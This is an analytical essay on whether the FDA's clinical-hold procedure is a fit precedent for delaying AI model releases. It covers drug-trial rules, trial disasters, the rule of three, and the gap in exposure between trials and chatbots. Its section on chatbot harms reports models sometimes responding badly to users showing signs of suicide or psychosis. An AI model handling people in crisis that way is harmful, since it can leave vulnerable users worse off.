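# Drug trials and AI model releases: does the clinical hold comparison survive the difference in exposure?

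## The clinical hold and its comparison with AI release

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, that delays a proposed drug study or suspends one already under way. People who want the US government to be able to delay the release of an advanced AI model often point to the FDA. Of the agency's powers, the hold seems closest to a simple delay, because officials can issue it at short notice, even before anyone has taken the drug, and without first deciding whether the drug is any good.

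An obvious weakness of the comparison is the difference in exposure, meaning the contact with a drug or model, or with its effects, that puts a person at risk. A drug study usually involves a modest number of people who have agreed to take part, are watched by doctors, and can stop taking the drug. A model release may reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet. How much this difference matters depends on details of the hold that tend not to come up in the political debate, so this section covers the rules first.

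### From filing to first dose

Before testing an unapproved drug in people in the United States, the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the study) files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. Sections 312.40 and 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations govern this process. Their current text is in *Investigational New Drug Application* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

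An initial IND centres on a general plan of investigation and the protocols (detailed study plans) for the first human studies, with supporting evidence such as animal toxicology results. The amount of evidence the sponsor must submit depends on how novel the drug is, what earlier studies found, and what risks are known or suspected. The FDA's review focuses on participants' safety in first-in-human studies and expands to include scientific quality only in later, larger trials.

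The process then goes like this:

1. The FDA receives the IND and tells the sponsor in writing the date on which it did so. A thirty-day clock runs from that date.
2. During the thirty days no investigator may give the drug to a human subject, unless the FDA sends word early that the study may begin.
3. If thirty days pass and the FDA has not imposed a hold, the IND goes into effect and the study may start. The sponsor does not need a licence or a letter of approval, or indeed any reply at all.
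4. If the FDA does impose a hold within that time, the study stays shut until the agency lifts it.

Step 3 is a default to proceed, which means an activity may begin if the regulator has not objected by a deadline. Even if the FDA does not object, the sponsor and investigators must still comply with separate rules on informed consent and on review by an institutional review board, an ethics panel that protects the people in the study.

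The default is the opposite for studies that enrol people without their informed consent under a special provision for emergency research. The sponsor must file a separate IND, the FDA must give a written determination within thirty days, and the study may not begin without the agency's written authorization.

### What a hold requires, and how it ends

The FDA can impose a hold on a Phase 1 study, the stage at which a new drug first enters humans, on any of five grounds:

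- the study exposes or would expose its subjects to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run it;
- the investigator brochure, which tells those investigators what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the study shuts out men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to reproduction (with some exceptions).

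Under the fourth ground, the one to keep in mind for AI, the FDA can impose a hold without finding that a drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to tell. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives several examples. The animal data may not support the dose, route or duration proposed for humans, or the product's impurities may be too poorly characterised to judge. The sponsor may also plan to dose every subject at the same time, instead of staggering them, when the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. Changing the schedule would presumably fix this last problem, which has nothing to do with the drug's chemistry.

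All five grounds for a clinical hold also apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, the largest of which usually enrol several thousand people at most. The FDA can also place these trials on hold if the study plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Further grounds cover access to unapproved drugs outside ordinary trials, and studies that lack proper controls.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold with little formal procedure. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, it first tries to resolve the problem by talking with the sponsor. If that fails, an official at the level of division director can issue the hold, even by telephone. The order must identify the affected studies and briefly explain the basis for the hold, and the full written explanation can follow up to thirty days later. To terminate an IND, by contrast, the FDA must ordinarily propose the termination,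 give the sponsor thirty days to respond, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. The sponsor gets none of these protections before a hold, although it can ask the agency to reconsider. The sponsor must comply with a hold but is free to ignore comments the FDA makes on a study without issuing one.

When the FDA wrote the clinical hold procedure into its regulations in 1987, several commenters welcomed having it in writing, but a number objected to the proposed criteria and to how the agency would impose holds, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

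During a hold on a running study, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects and put them on the drug. Patients already in the study should come off it unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety, since abrupt withdrawal can also harm a patient. A hold can cover only some of the studies under an IND, and the FDA distinguishes complete holds from partial ones in its guidance to sponsors.

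To get a hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response, a written answer to every deficiency that the FDA cited. The agency then has thirty calendar days to reply in writing, either removing the hold or explaining why it remains. Congress set that deadline by statute, and the FDA amended its regulation in 1998 to match. If the FDA misses the deadline, the study still may not resume until the agency says that the hold is over, whereas a new study may begin if the FDA does not respond to the initial application in time. If every study under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the agency may move the whole application to inactive status.

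A sponsor with an IND in effect may test the drug on study subjects, but may not distribute it commercially or promote it as safe or effective. Selling the drug to the public requires marketing approval, which the FDA decides on later, based on evidence of safety and effectiveness from the sponsor's trials.

### What "release" means for an AI model

The AI side of the comparison needs a distinction of its own, because "releasing a model" can mean two quite different acts.

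A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and get answers over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. Releasing a hosted model means opening access to it. The developer can give everyone access at once or carry out a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens in steps. Either way, the developer can later narrow access or shut it off.

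Releasing an open-weight model means publishing its weights. Anyone can then download and copy them, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer can take down its download page, but it cannot disable the copies that people already have.

An FDA clinical hold can delay a proposed study or suspend one that is already running. A hold on a hosted model could likewise delay access or close it again after release. For an open-weight model, only the delay has a clear counterpart. A government could order the developer to withhold the weights, but an order issued the day after publication would stop very little.

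### How the comparison entered AI policy

In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the large AI companies, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Asked what rules he would write, Marcus's first proposal was a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. He argued that if a company is about to put something in front of a hundred million people, somebody ought to look at it beforehand. He also asked for an agency that would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Critics can now use the number of people exposed as an argument against the comparison, but it was Marcus's main reason for making it.

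The idea reached the White House three years later. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old vulnerabilities in widely used software, and gave only a handful of partner companies access. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on such models. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

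At that point the government had no power of this kind over AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit with about 30 staff, had conducted 40 model evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. It was unclear that day whether Hassett meant to replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reported that the White House had not immediately answered that question.

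Taken literally, Hassett's sentence describes marketing approval. Nobody has to prove a drug safe for an IND to take effect, since the trials are partly meant to find out how safe it is. The most prominent recent version of the idea also describes marketing approval. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, said on a podcast that developers should have to convince a federal regulator before release, as drug companies do with "about $1 billion worth of work", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. A power modelled on the clinical hold would require much less. The developer would file its evidence and wait a short period, then could release the model unless the government acted to stop it.

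*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), published the same week as Hassett's remark, came somewhat closer to discussing the testing stage. It contrasted AI companies, which test their own products privately, with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a framework set by the FDA. Hatheway's complaint about the White House plan was that officials might review a model without the review having any consequence. A clinical hold is one answer to that complaint, because it lets regulators issue an order when a reviewer has doubts.

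The White House began to back away from the licensing idea within hours of Hassett's interview. Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The idea met resistance from both the technology industry and other parts of the White House, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. President Trump then called off the signing of a draft order on 21 May because he worried that it "could have been a blocker", even though the draft was voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

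On 2 June Trump signed an order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes as creating a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI and crypto czar until March and still co-chaired the President's science council, addressed the FDA comparison directly. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he wrote that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime". Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

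Krishnan was ruling out only a central agency whose permission every developer would need. In the preceding weeks, the same administration had intervened against two companies. Export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made major changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive. Two weeks after Krishnan's interview, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the White House was weighing an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, modeled on the body that polices stockbrokers. Part of the appeal was predictability, since technology companies had found the government's approach inconsistent. So in mid-2026 American officials were already holding models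 back by improvised means while rejecting the FDA label. The clinical hold is of practical interest here because it is a worked-out procedure for the same kind of act, with written grounds and a defined way for the sponsor to have it lifted.

Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objects to the choice of regulator rather than to the difference in exposure. The cancelled draft would have given classified testing to the National Security Agency, whereas the FDA is a civilian body that makes its rules after public comment, publishes its evaluations and answers to the courts. This is a fair point about the FDA as a whole, but it fits the clinical hold less well, since the written explanation of a hold goes to the sponsor and section 312.42 does not require the agency to publish it. Choosing a different agency would meet Görgen's objection but would not change the number of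 people a model reaches.

### The exposure objection

The exposure objection is the claim that the clinical hold is no precedent for AI release because it governs small, consenting, monitored and stoppable exposure. Written out as an argument, it has two stated premises and needs a third to be valid:

1. The hold can be quick and light because the exposure it governs is small, consenting, monitored and stoppable.
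2. The release of an AI model has none of these features.
3. A legal power is a precedent for a new setting only if the conditions that justify it are also present there. (This is the premise that usually goes unstated.)
4. So the hold is no precedent for delaying a release.

"Quick" refers to the thirty days and the telephone call. "Light" means that the sponsor may start without anyone's approval and that the FDA may stop the study without a hearing. The most plausible argument that the kind of exposure justifies either is that it limits the harm from mistakes. If the FDA overlooks a problem and lets the thirty days run out, the harm falls on a few dozen people who knew that they were taking a risk, and the doctors watching them can stop the dosing. If the FDA holds a sound study, that study starts late, which can seriously harm patients with no other treatment, but relatively few of them.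 A rough and fast procedure is tolerable where both kinds of error stay small. On this view, neither stays small with a major model release, because a mistaken failure to object may be irreversible and a mistaken hold keeps a useful product from an enormous number of people.

The regulation gives the first premise some support. Phase 1 studies generally involve 20 to 80 people under close monitoring, participants must ordinarily consent, and a hold on a running study takes patients off the drug. The emergency-research exception is better evidence because it shows that the procedure changes when one of these features is missing. When a study proceeds without consent, the sponsor can no longer treat the FDA's silence as permission to proceed. The support for size is weaker, since the FDA can issue the same order in the same way against a study of 30 people or one of 3,000.

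As for the second premise, the objector can point out that a popular model reaches its users all at once, that no doctor examines them, and that published weights cannot be recalled. Consent also fails, because users may have little idea what they are agreeing to, and many of the people at risk are outsiders, whom a drug or model can harm even though they never used it. For example, if someone uses a model like Mythos to attack a computer network, the network's owner has not consented.

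Someone can accept every one of those facts and come out on the other side:

1. The state may delay a drug study even though its exposure is small, consenting, monitored and stoppable.
2. The release of an AI model has none of these features.
3. An activity that lacks them is, other things being equal, riskier than one that has them.
4. If the state may delay the safer of two activities in order to protect people, it has more reason to delay the riskier one.
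5. So the state has more reason to delay a model release than to delay a drug study.

Lawyers call this an argument a fortiori, from the stronger case. The second premise is word for word the same in both arguments. They disagree about whether the FDA may act quickly and lightly *because* the exposure is so contained, as the objector says, or *even though* it is, as the rival says.

The dispute depends partly on what the clinical hold is supposed to be a precedent for. The exposure objection is most persuasive about procedure, meaning the thirty days, the default to proceed, and how little a regulator must show to impose a hold. The rival argument concerns the power to delay itself, and doesn't specify how long a government should wait or what should happen when time runs out. The two conclusions are therefore less opposed than they look. Even if the exposure objection were fully sound, it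 would only remove one argument for delaying releases, without showing that the state should leave them alone.

The rival argument also depends heavily on the phrase "other things being equal". Wide exposure multiplies whatever danger a model has, so showing that a more exposed product is riskier requires some evidence about the danger itself. A drug that has never been tested in humans can kill the first person who takes it, while a minor update to a chatbot may reach a hundred million people and hurt hardly anyone. Delaying a release also withholds more benefit when more people would gain from it. An objector can therefore concede that a release puts more people at risk and still deny that the state has, on balance, more reason to delay it.

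The shared premise combines four claims, and some can be true when others are false. For example, giving a handful of companies access to Mythos was also a release. The model had few direct users, and Anthropic could later withdraw it from the servers. But the outsiders whose software those companies could now probe had not consented.

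## How many people a trial and a release expose

The claim about the number of people exposed looks the hardest to dispute of the four in the exposure objection. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or 15 million for every subject in a Phase 1 programme of 80 people. But how much this ratio matters depends on the kind of harm, and for some harms it matters little.

### How a first human study limits harm

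Drug testing usually involves 20 to 80 people in Phase 1, no more than several hundred in Phase 2, and several hundred to several thousand in Phase 3, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*.

Even the first 20 to 80 subjects normally take the drug in stages. In a common design, the investigators split them into groups of perhaps six or eight and give the first group a dose well below the level that harmed animals. They then wait, examine the subjects and their blood tests, and give the next group a higher dose only if they find nothing worrying. Within a group, they may also treat one person before the others, so that only one person is exposed when the least is known about that dose.

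Exposure therefore has two measures, the total number of people who take the drug and the number who take it before anyone has seen what it did to the first to take it. Three well-known disasters happened in studies with few participants. Two of them took place in Europe, outside the FDA's authority, so they are better evidence about small studies than about how well the hold works.

### Three small trials that went badly wrong

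TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulates T cells, a part of the immune system. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia, rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis. On 13 March 2006 eight healthy men took part in its first human trial, in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. The fullest account is *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the intensive care doctors who treated the six.

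The eight volunteers were due to receive their infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m. Five of the six men on the drug developed a severe headache, typically about an hour after their infusion and never sooner than 50 minutes. Five volunteers had therefore already had their infusion, and a sixth was due, before anyone could have known that something was wrong. All six men on the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All of them survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

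The trial harmed only six people because only six received the drug. A longer gap between doses would probably have limited the harm to one, since the drug affected every man who received it and the first would have fallen ill before the second got his dose. The expert group that the British government convened afterwards recommended that in trials of this type only one person should get the first dose, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else gets the drug, according to *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

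Raising the dose in steps could not have helped, because the first dose was already too high. TeGenero had tested the antibody in animals, including primates, and reported no reactions like the ones in London. A later review, *TGN1412*, notes that the primates had released low levels of cytokines, the signalling molecules behind the men's reaction, and that this should have prompted more caution. It also concludes that calculating a starting dose from the level that seemed harmless in animals "proved dangerously wrong".

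Fialuridine harmed patients much more slowly. It was a promising drug for hepatitis B, and in 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was testing it in 15 outpatients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), investigators randomly assigned patients to a daily dose of 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight and planned to treat them for six months. Most of the patients had already taken part in a shorter trial of the drug.

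Peltz and Glenn recount in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that the trial's results looked good for eight weeks, with the virus declining and very few adverse events. Then in June, one patient was suddenly hospitalized with liver failure. The investigators told all the others to stop taking the drug, but six more developed severe toxicity over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and two survived with emergency liver transplants.

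Researchers identified no toxicity in four clinical trials of fialuridine before the fatal one in 1993, according to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*. The difference in 1993 was the length of treatment. Peltz and Glenn report no evidence of toxicity in five participants in the fatal trial who took the drug for less than four weeks. A trial ten times as large but only four weeks long might well have shown no toxicity either.

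The third drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme called FAAH that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The Portuguese company Bial intended it for chronic pain and anxiety, among other conditions, and a contract firm, Biotrial, ran the first human study in Rennes, France. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) describes a study that followed the usual order. The investigators gave single doses, increasing them in steps to 100 mg, and then tested how food affected the drug. Neither stage produced a serious adverse event. Next they gave people a dose every day, and after five or six days six participants, all on the highest dose, suffered serious adverse events that included brain injury, and one of them died.

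The animal studies had contained some warnings. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports several deaths as researchers raised the dose to find the most that animals could tolerate, and unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic level. But hundreds of research participants had taken other drugs that block the same enzyme, FAAH, without similar events, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The same paper says American and European regulators eventually concluded that the harm came from some effect peculiar to BIA 10-2474 and not from blocking FAAH.

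In these three trials 19 people suffered severe harm and six of them died. Far more people would have been harmed if drugs this dangerous had gone straight to pharmacies, so keeping the trials small limited the toll. It did not reduce the risk to each subject. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, and fialuridine harmed nearly half the patients in its trial. Keeping the trials small also could not make a slow harm appear sooner, or show from single doses what repeated doses would do.

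All three drugs also harmed a large share of the people who took them at the wrong dose or for long enough, which is why such small groups exposed the problem. Small trials can miss rarer harms. If a drug injures one person in a hundred, there is about a 55% chance that a study of 60 people will see no injuries.

### What a clean result in n people rules out

Statisticians have a simple way of working out how much a clean result tells you, known as the rule of three. Suppose a drug harms each person who takes it with probability $p$, independently of what happens to anyone else. The chance that one subject escapes harm is $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ subjects escape is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a trial in which nobody comes to harm would take remarkable luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that luck has a probability of only 5%:

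$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 subjects the bound is 3/60, or 5% (4.9% by exact calculation). For 3,000 subjects it is 0.1%, or one person in a thousand.

The number three comes from using 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the numerator rises to about 4.6. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for more than 30 people. If none of the six men who received TGN1412 had been harmed, the exact upper bound on the drug's rate of harm would still have been 39%.

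Drug-safety staff use the rule routinely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance has companies use it to state the frequency of some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can overstate the frequency, because the rule gives an upper bound and the true rate may be anywhere from zero up to that bound.

The ceiling also applies only to the kind of exposure the trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a clean result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The early fialuridine trials were too short, so their clean record put a ceiling on the harm from a short course but not from a long one.

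### From 3,000 people to 1.2 billion

The bound matters most in relation to the number of people exposed next. If nobody in a group suffered a particular serious harm, the bound is the highest rate of that harm that this result leaves open. The table shows that rate multiplied by the size of the next group. The group sizes are round figures in the range that the FDA's regulations describe, except for the million patients, which is just an example.

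| People unharmed so far | Highest rate left open | Next group | People harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 300 in Phase 2 | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 in Phase 3 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million patients after marketing approval | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 billion weekly users | 1.2 million |

During the trials, each group is only several times larger than the last, and the number of people who could suffer from an undetected harm stays in the tens. A developer who tested a model on 3,000 people, saw no serious harm, and then released it to 1.2 billion could not rule out harm to 1.2 million of them. The real figure could be zero. But to rule out more than 1,000 injuries by this method, the developer would need to test 3.6 million people and see no serious harm.

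The figure of 1.2 billion comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Engadget's live report from the event that September, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), says Sam Altman applied it to ChatGPT itself. In December the number was still above 1.2 billion, and more than 100 million people were paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

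Not every model release reaches all of a product's users. Subscribers and free users may get different models, and a developer may offer its newest model to a few customers first. Still, one decision can give most users a new model quickly. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that when ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default that same week for everyone on its Free and Go plans.

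The exposure objection is strong for harms of this sort. If a drug sponsor misses a one-in-a-thousand harm in the early trials, it will probably appear in a handful of Phase 3 subjects, though it may not be recognised. If an AI developer misses a harm at the same rate and goes from a few thousand testers to a billion users, it would affect a million people.

### Rofecoxib

Exposure to a drug also jumps when it is approved for marketing. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is probably the best-known example of the harm that can follow. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Around 5,000 patients had taken it in the trials Merck submitted, mostly for fairly short periods, and those trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. By the time Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, tens of millions of people had used it. In *The Lancet* the following year, the FDA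 safety officer David Graham and his colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States alone.

The rule of three would not have helped to detect this harm, because it applies only when nobody has suffered the harm, and in any large group of middle-aged patients some will have heart attacks whatever they take. Investigators needed a comparison group, and they got one in a trial called APPROVe, in which about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps took rofecoxib or a placebo. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 1.50 per 100 patients per year on the drug and 0.78 on the placebo, and the gap became apparent only after 18 months. In an earlier trial, in 2000, patients had also had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on another painkiller, naproxen, but researchers disagreed about whether rofecoxib was causing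 heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

Rofecoxib is evidence that some harms of drugs, too, first appear on a mass scale, after the small and closely watched studies are over. That weakens the contrast between drugs and AI models, although it makes a model's release look more like the sale of a drug than like a study that the FDA could put on hold. Rofecoxib is also evidence that a very large number of users is not enough by itself to reveal a harm. Tens of millions of people took the drug, but the evidence that ended its sale came from 2,600 people, because half of them had taken something else and could be compared with the rest.

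### Small shares of a very large number

The best-known figures on harm among chatbot users do not come from a comparable trial. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

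ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into weekly counts of about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent. If the same shares held among 1.2 billion users, the counts would be 840,000 and 1.8 million. Nobody has shown that they do, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

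The uncertainty comes partly from how rare these conversations are. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy. A system that looks for signs of psychosis in chat messages has the same problem, and making it slightly stricter or looser can change the total a lot. The categories also overlap, so adding their counts would count some people twice.

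More importantly, these are prevalence figures, which estimate how many people show signs of a condition while using ChatGPT but do not show that ChatGPT caused it. In any population this large, many people will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some will talk to a chatbot about it, which may help some of them. To estimate from these figures how many people were harmed, one would need to know in how many of these conversations the model responded badly, and how often a bad response left the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

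OpenAI partly answers the first question and does not answer the second. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, it scored its updated GPT-5 model as behaving as desired 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate how many the model fails each week, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to make the model fail and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For real traffic it gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% drop in responses that fell short.

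The estimates are still useful for judging scale. They show that a change in how a model handles one conversation in thousands can help or harm hundreds of thousands of people.

### When a head count is the right measure

The calculations so far assume that harm falls on users one at a time and that each additional user adds a little more, but some of the harms people fear from AI work differently.

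The first kind of harm grows with the number of users. If each user runs a risk $p$ of injury, then $N$ users will suffer about $Np$ injuries. Bad responses to people in crisis plausibly follow this pattern, as the heart attacks from rofecoxib did. The number of people exposed is the right measure for such harms, provided one also has some idea of $p$. If $p is small enough, a billion users can suffer less harm in total than the 15 patients on fialuridine did. Benefits may also grow with the number of users, which affects how much people lose from a delay.

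The number of users is a poor measure of risk when the harm needs only one capable malicious user. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten million is both able and willing to carry out a serious attack with a model's help. Among 1.2 billion users, there would be about 120 such people. If the developer cut the number of users by 90%, about 12 would remain, and the chance of at least one would still be above 99.99%. The developer would have to cut the number of users to 1.2 million to lower that chance to about 11%. Even that figure understates the risk from a small release, because attackers are not a random sample of the public and will look for a model that suits them.

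Checking who the users are would reduce the risk of an attack much more than limiting how many there are. Giving Mythos to a handful of partner companies lowered that risk partly because Anthropic had chosen them. The number of victims depends much more on what the attacker targets than on how many people use the model, and most victims may not be users. A drug trial has no close equivalent, since a volunteer who receives an experimental antibody cannot ordinarily use it to harm strangers.

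The rule of three doesn't help here because, on the same illustrative figures, 3,000 ordinary testers would almost certainly include no capable attacker. We would learn almost nothing about the risk from seeing none of them do anything terrible. A much smaller group of experts deliberately trying to misuse the model could find out far more. The exposure objection is therefore weaker than it appears for this kind of harm, because closing most of the gap between 80 people and 1.2 billion would leave the danger roughly unchanged.

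A single failure can also harm many people at once. A model with 1.2 billion users could have two flaws that each harm 1,200 people a year on average. The first harms users separately, about 1,200 of them every year. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being triggered, and then harms 1.2 million people together, so in almost every year it would go unnoticed. Testing would probably miss it too, because it breaks the assumption that harm to one user is independent of harm to another. If the trigger doesn't occur during the test, none of the 3,000 testers will see the flaw, and their 3,000 clean results will be little better evidence of its absence than one clean result.

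OpenAI's dots, personal agents introduced in September 2026, show how such a failure might happen. Each dot is always on and acts without being prompted. According to Mediasat, dots watch for changes in a user's connected email and calendar, and can sign in to websites if the user allows it. If a shared flaw made them all misread a certain kind of email, every user who received one could have problems on the same morning, before anyone noticed a pattern.

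For such failures, the relevant count is the number of people exposed before the first warning, rather than the number who will eventually use the model. The TGN1412 trial went wrong in this way with only eight volunteers, because most of them had received their infusion before anyone developed a headache. Regulators can already place a clinical hold on a risky drug study for planning to dose every subject at once. Moving every free user to a new model in the same week is similar, and a regulator could object to the timetable without objecting to the model.

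## Consent of trial subjects, users and outsiders

The six men whom TGN1412 put in intensive care had agreed to take an experimental drug. According to the exposure objection, the FDA can be quick and light partly because the people at risk in a study have accepted the risk, whereas the users of an AI model have accepted very little and outsiders have accepted nothing. The objection is mostly right about who consents to what, but it is much less clear that the FDA's power to hold a study is acceptable because of consent.

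### What a trial subject agrees to

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves and what could go wrong. For studies that the FDA regulates, the rules are in Part 50 of Title 21, and eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* has the current text. An investigator who wants someone's consent must:

- disclose the study's purpose, length and procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternative treatments that might suit the person better;
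- explain all this in language the person understands;
- leave enough time for a decision, with as little coercion or undue influence as possible;
- make clear that the person may refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty.

Where appropriate, the investigator must also warn that the drug may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to pass on new findings that might change a subject's mind about taking part. The consent form may not make subjects give up their legal rights, or release, or appear to release, the sponsor from liability for negligence.

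In practice, people often consent to trials without fully understanding them. In 2015 Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of what trial participants understood. The share who understood a given point ranged from about half for randomization to about three-quarters for the freedom to withdraw.

### What users and outsiders agree to

People accept OpenAI's terms of use by using ChatGPT. The terms in effect for American consumers in 2025 warned that answers could be inaccurate and should not be treated as a sole source of truth. They also sent most disputes to arbitration. They capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, a limit that a drug trial's consent form could hardly include.

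Few people read such terms. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses including one that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A developer may disclose much more about a model's dangers in a system card, a technical report on its testing, but users don't have to open it before typing a question.

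Users can leave by closing the app, probably with less awkwardness than a patient who tells a doctor that she is quitting a trial. But their agreement to the terms covers whatever model the developer supplies next. When OpenAI changes the default model for everyone on its free plan, it does not have to ask them to agree again or tell them what its testers found.

Outsiders do not consent to the risks of an AI model. If someone uses a model to attack a network, the network's owner has seen no terms of use and has no agreement to withdraw from. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval could work for AI, and they list the potentially transmissible nature of AI's risks among the ways in which it fits poorly. Some AI tests have also affected outside organisations without the model being released.

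### Willing subjects and the power to stop a study

None of the FDA's five grounds for holding a Phase 1 study mentions consent. The agency can stop a study even if every subject has read and understood the consent form and is eager to begin. This suggests that consent is not what makes a hold appropriate.

Patients have tried to use their consent to get drugs without the FDA's permission. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, argued in court that terminally ill adults had a constitutional right to take unapproved drugs that had been through Phase 1. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007. Congress later made consent a reason to limit the FDA's control in some cases. Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, some people with life-threatening illnesses can take a drug that has completed Phase 1 without the FDA's permission, if they give written informed consent, have exhausted approved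 treatments and cannot join a trial.

The usual liberal view of risk follows John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. A strict follower of Mill would find the clinical hold hard to defend, since it stops people from taking risks with their own bodies, but would not object in principle to delaying a product that endangers strangers.

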